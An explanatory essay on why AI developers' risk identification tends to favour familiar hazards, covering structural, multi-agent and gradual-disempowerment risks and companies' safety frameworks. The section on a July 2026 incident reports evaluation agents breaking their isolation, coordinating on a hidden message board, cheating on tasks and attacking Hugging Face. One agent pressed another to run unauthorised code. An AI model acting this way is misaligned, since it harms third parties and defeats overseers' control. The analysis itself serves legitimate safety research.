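# Why open-ended risk identification drifts toward familiar and measurable AI hazards

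## What open-ended risk identification is and what it means for it to drift

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which an organisation works out what could go wrong, before it estimates how likely or severe each possibility is. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long practised it on products with a known purpose. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models now practise it on systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. Some have signed the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), and must assess the risks that the Code names and search for others of several broad types.

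An open-ended search is meant to find risks that no existing list names. Critics say that people who run such searches in AI keep finding CBRN uplift (help from a model that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain or use), cyber offence, and a narrow form of loss of control in which a single model escapes its developer's oversight. They say developers neglect harm from changed incentives and institutions, from the interaction of several AI systems, or from a slow erosion of human influence. If they are right, the search has drifted. But people may also keep finding the familiar categories because those are the most important ones.

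### Hazards, risk sources and risks

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies ISO's wording to AI. ISO defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks", which includes identifying risk sources, events, their causes and their potential consequences. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. ISO reserves the word "hazard" for a source of potential harm that has a harmful property, condition or state of its own, such as high voltage or a pathogen. If a bare cable is the hazard, somebody touching it is the event and the injury is the consequence. In AI, the hazard may be a capability (finding exploitable flaws in software), a behaviour (deceiving the people who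 test the model) or a condition of use (access to a company's payment system).

Other risk sources are not inherently harmful. Ziosi and colleagues give ambiguous decision authority, poor data and badly specified objectives as examples. A team looking for AI hazards that are inherently harmful, as high voltage is, can fail to notice that nobody in the organisation has the power to stop a release.

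ISO standards define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The choice matters because a claim of drift depends on which hazards are important. Under the first definition, a company could rank hazards by their effect on its own objectives, and a hazard that mostly hurts outsiders would rank low without anyone having made a mistake. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, and "importance" below likewise means how likely and how severe the harm is.

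### Searching with a list and without one

An organisation can work from risks that others have documented in a taxonomy or database, or it can ask experts and affected people an open question. The ISO definition allows both. *Risk identification*, a terminology entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and stakeholders' needs among the possible inputs.

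Koessler and Schuett, in a 2023 paper that Ziosi and colleagues discuss, recommend risk taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks. They also warn that taxonomies take a long time to build and can convey a false sense of completeness. A user who has worked through every heading may feel finished even if the list leaves out important risks.

*The AI risk repository (2024)*, which describes a large database of AI risks from published frameworks, takes a middle way. The researchers sorted a sample of risks into an existing taxonomy and noted the themes that did not fit. They then revised the categories, coded a further sample and repeated the process over three rounds until the categories stopped changing. The final version sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome was intended and when they occur. Each of these has an "Other" option,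 which keeps risks that don't fit visible. Without that option, someone filling in a checklist has to force such a risk into the nearest category or leave it out.

### Four stages from idea to tracked risk

Whichever method a developer uses, a candidate risk has to get through four stages before it affects what the developer does. First, someone has to think of it. Second, it has to pass screening, when people decide which candidates to keep before any detailed work. Third, someone has to analyse it by gathering evidence on how the harm could happen and estimating its likelihood and severity. Finally, the developer has to track it, with a named owner and repeated checks as models change.

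This division differs from the one in the standards, where thinking of a risk and describing it both belong to identification and the estimates come later. But it shows that people drop candidate risks during screening before anyone has estimated how important they are. They have to rely on impressions, and they can easily confuse how important a risk seems with how clear it seems.

CBRN uplift is an example of a clear candidate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes it as an intentional, linear, first-order risk that comes from misuse of a capable model and has a direct pathway to harm. A screening committee can picture the attacker, and analysts can break the attack into steps, test the model on each, and reuse the test on the next model. Harm that emerges over several years from the choices of many firms has no attacker to picture,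 no clear steps to test, and no test to reuse. But a direct pathway can also make a harm more likely, so the fact that CBRN uplift passes each stage easily does not by itself prove bias.

### Drift and the explanations that compete with it

Drift is the tendency of an open-ended search to end with established categories for reasons other than their importance. If two hazards are equally likely and severe, but the familiar one has a better chance of reaching the final list, the search drifts. This might happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because a test for the familiar hazard already exists, the staff trained in that field, or a regulator has named the category.

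Under warranted convergence, by contrast, a familiar risk is no more likely to be listed than an equally important unfamiliar one. The established categories fill the list because earlier researchers found the worst dangers first.

A developer may openly decide to study a few hazards and leave others to somebody else. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)*, a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), notes that some definitions leave out certain harms to focus the analysis on specific hazards. This is deliberate prioritisation, and a search that stops at its declared boundary has not drifted by doing so. But we can still ask whether the people who drew the boundary chose what was important or what was convenient.

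Some hazards are missing through ignorance, because nobody inside or outside the company yet knows enough to think of them. Drift can also keep a team from thinking of a hazard, and the practical difference is whether the knowledge was available. The search has drifted if outside researchers had already described a hazard and the team never raised it because it was working from a standard list.

### A worked example

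Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten familiar and ten unfamiliar hazards, all equally important. At each of four stages, a familiar hazard has a 0.9 chance of passing and an unfamiliar one has a 0.6 chance. On average, about 6.6 familiar hazards (10 × 0.9⁴) and 1.3 unfamiliar ones (10 × 0.6⁴) remain after the four stages.

| Stage | Familiar hazards left | Unfamiliar hazards left | Familiar share of the list |
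|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Thought of | 9.0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Kept at screening | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% |
| Analysed | 7.3 | 2.2 | 77% |
| Tracked | 6.6 | 1.3 | 84% |

An observer would find nothing alarming at any single stage, because most of the unfamiliar candidates pass each one. But the difference in pass rates compounds across stages, so a search that began with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar hazards ends with five familiar ones for every unfamiliar one.

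The arithmetic depends on a fairly wide, constant gap between the pass rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, four stages would leave 6.6 and 5.2 out of every ten, and it would take about 28 stages to reach a ratio of five to one. Research on promotion at work has found similar limits. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) replicated a much-cited simulation in which small biases in performance ratings add up to a large advantage for men at the top of a firm. It found that the result needs a constant difference in average ratings and decades of typical promotion cycles, which is far more than four stages. But tracking can involve many stages, because a developer that reviews its risks for each new model could drop an unfamiliar one at any review.

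The same table could arise even if no stage favoured familiar hazards as such. If each stage passed important hazards at 0.9 and minor ones at 0.6, and the ten familiar hazards were important while the ten unfamiliar ones were minor, every row would be the same. The lopsided list would then be the right one, and a better search would make it even more lopsided. So the make-up of a final list cannot show whether a search has drifted. A hazard that is both important and unfamiliar would show this, because it has about a 66% chance of reaching the end if the stages respond to importance, but about 13% if they respond to familiarity.

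### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Records of rejected candidates would help most in distinguishing drift from other explanations. If a hazard was rejected because it scored low on likelihood and severity, that favours warranted convergence. Rejection for lack of a test or a responsible team points to drift, and rejection for falling outside the declared scope points to prioritisation. If the hazard never appears in the log, the failure came at the start, and the log alone cannot show whether the cause was drift or ignorance. Written reasons can be rationalisations, but counts of the candidates entering and leaving each stage would still show where the unfamiliar ones disappear.

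Such records are hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues say a risk register should document the scope, assumptions and methods of the search and the risks it identified, but their description doesn't include rejected candidates. Under the Code, developers describe their identification process and keep track of "key decisions", but they are not explicitly required to list the candidates they rejected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scores frameworks partly on whether the developer justifies and documents its exclusions. One framework covered cyber offence, automated AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons, but scored 0% on this criterion because it gave no reason for leaving out chemical, nuclear and radiological risks or manipulation. It also scored 0% for open-ended internal testing because it described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk.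 An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the developer considered manipulation and rejected it or never considered it.

An experiment could get around the missing records by giving the same model to several teams, handing a list of established categories to a random half of them, and comparing what they find. Survey researchers have done the equivalent with people's opinions. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes how Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared two forms of a question about what people most want in a job in 1979, one with five answers on a card and one open, and the two forms can produce very different results. In an example from the psychology textbook IntroPsych, which asked what children most need to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" when it was among the printed choices, but 4.6% mentioned it when people had to supply their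 own answers.

This does not prove that lists mislead. Most people may value independent thought but not think of it unprompted, in which case the list corrected an oversight. A gap between teams with and without a list would likewise show only that the list has an effect. To show drift, independent assessors who did not know which team had produced which candidate would have to rate the unfamiliar candidates as highly as the familiar ones. Finding no gap would be hard to interpret, because specialists would still remember the list after it was taken away.

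The remaining option is to compare the results of searches with an external reference. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as currently unclear which hazardous events a search should identify in a frontier system, so there is no definitive list to check against, but records of actual harm can serve as a substitute. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing platform. They compared these with 967 risks from the research literature and 869 incidents from a public database. Developers wrote mainly about technical limitations, safety and bias, while researchers wrote mainly about governance, society and human agency. Both groups gave too little space to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the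 incidents.

The study also shows how easily agreement can arise. The documents with substantive risk content held 37,401 mentions of risks before the researchers removed duplicates, around 13 for every distinct risk that remained. Some repetition is legitimate because related models share faults, but a good deal of it was copying, so treating mentions as independent judgments would have overstated the consensus.

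The comparison is only a starting point for a test of drift. Rao and colleagues suspect that both groups miss malicious use because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to foresee, which is closer to ignorance than to drift. The incident databases used as a benchmark are also biased. They rest largely on voluntary reports, so, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they may capture what attracts public attention rather than what is most probable or most severe, and they contain nothing that has yet to happen. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would enter the database only afterwards, and a gradual loss of human influence might never enter it, because it would have no specific date.

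## Structural, multi-agent and gradual risks

Whether searches neglect structural, multi-agent and gradual risks depends on what these risks are and how strong the evidence for them is. Each kind has a founding paper that explains how the harm would happen. The three kinds overlap, and some cases fit none of them neatly.

### Structural risk

In the late 2010s, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody used a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions.

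Their first illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, European railways ran to interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn defensive decisions, taken under uncertainty, into a large war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as designed. Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism without proving it.

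Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by imagining a change in one person. An attacker with different motives would not misuse the technology, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident. A risk is structural to the extent that any such change would leave it about the same. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

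Their main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack:

1. AI helps one state collect and process data, so that it can follow a rival's missiles and submarines more closely.
2. The rival begins to fear that it could lose those weapons in a surprise attack.
3. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself.
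4. A war begins, perhaps without any AI in the fighting.

A developer that tested the data-processing system would find that it worked well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that the scenario deserves attention, not that it is likely.

Incentives also affect how people build and run AI systems. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressure.

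The Uber case also shows why structural risk is hard to define, because the crash was an accident that also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up essay, notes that the term could be reserved for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague. This is a problem for a risk search because almost every harm has some incentive behind it, so a developer with a loose definition could claim to cover structural risk merely by covering accidents.

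The label "structural" can also obscure responsibility. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", by contrast, suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. At Uber, however, specific engineers switched off a brake.

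Both objections are somewhat weaker if structure is a question to ask about every hazard, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe present it. They wanted it to complement the ideas of misuse and accident. But a developer's risk list usually consists of separate entries, so a question that applies to all of them has no obvious place on it.

Most of the evidence for structural risk still comes from history and single cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a broader assessment based on model evaluations, incident records and expert judgment. It reports that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused tangible harm, while the longer-term effects of what it calls social cognition and structural risks are gradually accumulating in areas such as employment and education. This supports the view that structural harm is real, but also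 that the familiar categories are more pressing today. The assessment excludes military uses, so it provides no evidence on the nuclear example.

### Multi-agent risk

A structural risk may involve only one AI system, because people and institutions make the decisions that matter, whereas a multi-agent risk requires several systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. They wrote the report for the Cooperative AI Foundation because they thought developers were building and testing systems in isolation even though these systems would soon interact.

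"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts possible failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

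To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model was following a good rule. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers had built the clash into the experiment, and the models are now old, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it would happen. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating.

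They are less hopeful about conflict, because greater ability does not remove a clash of interests and may make the outcome worse. They cite a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 language models had to manage shared resources, such as fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Once one agent takes too much, the others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the collapse. Aligning every agent with its owner would not solve this if the owners want different things.

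There is evidence of collusion from a real market. In 2017, petrol stations in Germany began to adopt software that adjusted prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. In markets with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%. Such collusion could develop if one station's software cut its price and gained customers, but the other's soon matched the cut, so both earned less. After many rounds, each program would learn that undercutting lowers profits, and prices would settle at a higher level. This could happen without any agreement between the owners or messages between the programs. Tested alone, each program would look like a competent tool for setting prices.

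Such pricing programs are simple by current standards, and Hammond and colleagues conclude only that these algorithms may sometimes learn to collude. They expect the risk to grow as firms deploy more adaptive systems, because the financial rewards are large.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and several can contribute to the same failure.

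| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | A case that Hammond and colleagues discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which makes deception and failed bargains more likely | Agents that learn to manipulate financial markets |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group | Falsehoods and bias that spread through a network of AI systems |
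| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices among agents, favours undesirable behaviour | Language-model agents that fail to evolve cooperation |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops | The "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or cannot get out of rigid ones | Automated nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new goals or abilities | Several safe models that together get around safeguards |
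| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weak points | Attacks that spread from one agent to the next |

None of these factors is specific to AI. Firms collude, armies misread one another, and human traders cause panics. But Hammond and colleagues argue that AI systems differ from people and companies in ways that change both the dangers and the remedies. For example, a developer can copy one model into millions of agents, and those agents may act too fast, or in ways too complex, for people to follow. These differences are their reply to a sceptic who might say that multi-agent risk is a new name for problems that competition authorities and financial regulators already handle.

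Researchers also have a practical reason to put single systems first. Hammond and colleagues accept that nobody has solved the simpler problem of making one advanced system safe, and that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025. Their report leaves out almost all the benefits of such groups, including robustness and better cooperation, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

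### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without a model ever outwitting its developers and seizing power, which is what warnings about loss of control usually describe. The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's labour and thought.

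AI could weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. If firms replaced staff with AI because their competitors were doing so, workers' share of income would fall, and households would have less money with which to influence what the economy produces. The state would collect more of its tax from AI profits and less from people's work, so it would lose a reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Companies that had grown rich from AI could spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

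A remedy in one area can create a problem in another, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden". For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty but leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-driven activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative form would be hard to recognise as harm, since the economy would be growing and public services might improve.

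Oil states provide some evidence for this argument. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their people and tend to be less responsive to them. But these states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison is only partial. The economic data do not yet show the predicted decline. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so reassuring economic data could mislead until late in the process. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and no one has been able to check it as a forecast.

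Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in her 2025 account, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, caused by an abrupt and dire event, from accumulative risk, which builds up from less severe harms. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital security and biosecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. These harms slowly weaken political and economic systems, eventually triggering a catastrophic sequence of events in which society collapses.

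The two accounts are often grouped together but end differently. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep running smoothly after they stop serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event that finally triggers the catastrophe, but illustrates it with the displacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A team that took the definition literally would look for weakened resilience and possible shocks, and could miss a society whose institutions stop serving people without any critical event.

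Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts are implausible as they stand. He mainly objects that they treat technology as driving change and society as passively following. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The feedback loops in both scenarios only make matters worse, and he finds none that would slow the process down. He thinks neither scenario leaves enough room for serious opposition or social conflict, even though people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it.

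Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. They also argue that AI would weaken strikes, taxes and the threat of revolt as means of resistance. The disagreement is largely about timing. If people react only after AI has replaced them, they may have little leverage left. Jedlička expects them to react to the prospect of advanced AI, while employers and governments still need them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail.

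Despite his criticism, he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a major upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. This would be another hazard that no test of a model could reveal. Neither side can yet point to a society that has gone through gradual loss of control, and the evidence for it remains the weakest of the three.

### Hard cases at the boundaries

Two pricing agents that learn to keep prices high are a clear case of multi-agent risk. They may not be a case of structural risk, if a risk is structural only when changing one person's behaviour would not prevent the harm. In a market with two petrol stations, one owner switching the software off might restore competition. With fifty sellers, one owner doing so would make little difference, and the risk starts to look structural as well. If the owners had asked a common supplier to fix prices for them, it would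 clearly be misuse.

A race that shortens safety testing is a structural risk. Suppose three developers would each like to spend eight weeks testing a new model. One cuts this to four weeks to release first, and the others follow because they fear losing customers. A single developer could go back to eight weeks, but its competitors' models would still reach the public after four. This can happen without any AI systems interacting. The eventual harm may be a cyberattack using a model whose safeguards nobody had checked properly, and an incident database would probably file it under cyber offence without recording the race that caused it.

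A ministry that can no longer work without its AI system is a harder case. Suppose it first uses the system to process benefit claims and later to draft regulations. It doesn't replace the staff who leave, and after ten years nobody can do the work by hand. There may be only one AI model, one supplier and one minister in charge. If the main danger is that the system stops working, this is an ordinary problem of dependence, like a hospital's dependence on electricity, and a backup would help.

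The case becomes gradual loss of control if the system keeps working but officials can no longer judge or overrule its output. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may need even more AI to review such decisions. Even then, parliament could order the ministry to hire and train people again. The loss becomes hard to reverse only when other ministries, and parliament itself, depend on AI in the same way. Inspecting one ministry would not show whether this had happened.

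### Why these risks are hard to find

A developer looking for risks normally starts with a model and asks what it could do. In the German petrol market and the nuclear example, each system may pass every test because the harm comes from how several systems interact or how people respond to them. The developer would have to study a market or an international crisis instead, and it may lack the data and skills to do so.

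Often no event marks the start of these harms, so incident databases may miss them. Usually no single actor is responsible either. Each firm in a race can truthfully say that its own four-week test made little difference to the total risk, so no firm has a strong reason to be listed as the risk's owner in a risk register.

The damage may also be too thinly spread for any victim to notice. In a hypothetical case, pricing software adds three cents to a litre of petrol. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year loses €30, and ten million such drivers lose €300 million. Complaints from individuals would therefore be a poor way to find the problem.

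The three kinds of risk tend to have these features, but not always. The ministry depends on a single model, and Kasirzadeh's scenario has a critical event near its end. The features also make claims about these risks hard to disprove. Someone who predicts a harm that is slow, diffuse and invisible in any single case can always say that it is too early to see it. A screening team that asks for better evidence before taking such a claim further is not necessarily biased.

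### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. By 13 July, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

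The agents had not set out to attack anyone. Many had received tasks that the evaluation's designers had unintentionally made impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents found a way to cheat within hours, but they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

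The agents could do more by coordinating. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments when it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR judged that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, and OpenAI wrote that pooling their work took the agents well beyond what one might achieve. Agents also influenced one another's judgment. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

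OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. A single agent can show two of them, cheating and refusing to give up on an impossible task. The other two, unauthorised communication and adopting goals from other agents, need more than one agent. The group appears to have consisted mostly of copies of one model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) identifies an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

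The account has some gaps. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data omitted some of the communication, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Still, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure, and both accounts agree that the agents coordinated and that this mattered.

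A list with "cyber offence" on it had anticipated that a model might break into computer systems, which is why developers run such evaluations. But if the entry only prompts a test of how well one agent can exploit software, it does not cover what 700 agents can do together. Scoring each agent alone would not measure that, and this evaluation was meant to prevent the contact between agents that would have raised the question.

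Outside researchers had already described the danger in general terms. Hammond and colleagues listed "swarm attacks" in February 2025, 17 months earlier, and warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities that no member had. Field-wide ignorance is therefore a poor explanation. But listing a category in a taxonomy is much less specific than predicting that test agents would build their own message board. One of the investigators admitted to being surprised in "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", published in *Planned Obsolescence*.

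OpenAI also had more specific warnings. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed agents using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules later that month. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher access and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect. The evaluations then resumed, and agents soon set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

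OpenAI had therefore already thought of the risk, since it had tried to keep the agents apart, and some of its staff had seen them communicate. But that information got lost before anyone analysed what the communication meant. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' contact. They treated the outage as a security problem and chose fixes suited to one. This is consistent with drift, in which people treat an unfamiliar hazard as a familiar one, but also with an ordinary failure to pass information between teams. OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures when it published its account.

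## Which risks developers' frameworks and tests cover

The Hugging Face incident is a single case, so it cannot show whether developers in general look beyond familiar hazards. Researchers have looked for a wider pattern in public safety frameworks, where developers state which severe risks they track, and in public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that people use to compare models. Both leave out most structural, multi-agent and gradual risks, but they concentrate on different hazards.

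### What twelve companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, kept the promise, and six did not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one.

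The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, the median was 16% and the highest score was OpenAI's 32%.

Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and they choose from mostly the same ones: CBRN uplift, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which often means AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues suggest, but those domains are familiar too. Tracking its models' effect on wages or on nuclear crises would apparently not raise a company's coverage score, so a high score mainly shows that a company covers the usual risks.

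Few companies explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria that a risk must meet, but do not say which criteria the excluded risks fail. Cohere says it rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them methodologically immature. This reason does not address how severe the harm could be.

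Companies scored lowest on finding risks that nobody has listed. Nine scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. The criterion requires open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave without a fixed list of failures to look for. Amazon and G42 hint that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a search designed to find new categories of risk.

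Some companies do promise to look for new risks. On a separate criterion, about watching for such risks after release, Meta and Cohere each scored 50%. Meta describes regular workshops and threat-modelling exercises in which staff work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and it allows for "entirely new risk domains". However, Meta does not say how often it holds these exercises. Its procedure for adding a new risk also starts only when a model can enable a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a model that contributes to part of one.

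In the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from late 2023, OpenAI made the search for unknown risks one of five main elements. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for adding "new or nascent categories of risk" and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. They found no equivalent commitment in the 2025 version. OpenAI had made the commitment before, so the omission can't be because the company never thought of it. The company may still do the work without promising to.

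This uncertainty affects all the scores, because Stelling and colleagues assess only the frameworks. They give no credit for research papers, such as one from 2022 in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, since a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since stopped. Companies can also do less than their frameworks promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which scores are too high or too low.

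SaferAI, too, has a stake in the results. It helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of the study's authors. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessors count. SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost level, at 21% and 20%, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. The finding about unlisted risks depends less on such choices, because a score of 0% mostly means that the framework has no passage on the subject, while choosing between 25% and 50% takes judgment.

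A public promise to search for unlisted risks also matters even if a company already does so, because without the promise it can stop and nobody outside will notice.

### How three leading developers' lists have changed

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document about its legal obligations in California and the EU, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

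| Developer and version | Risks it tracks with thresholds | Main changes to the list | What happens to other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Added misaligned AI as a threshold; narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological weapons | The usage policy, research on societal impacts and separate legal documents deal with them |
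| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Since 2024, added manipulation and misalignment, and dropped autonomy as a separate domain | Continuing research may add new domains |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Since 2023, dropped persuasion and narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical weapons | "Research categories" hold risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking |

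Developers do change the lists of risks their frameworks cover. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, along with scenarios in which a model resists being shut down.

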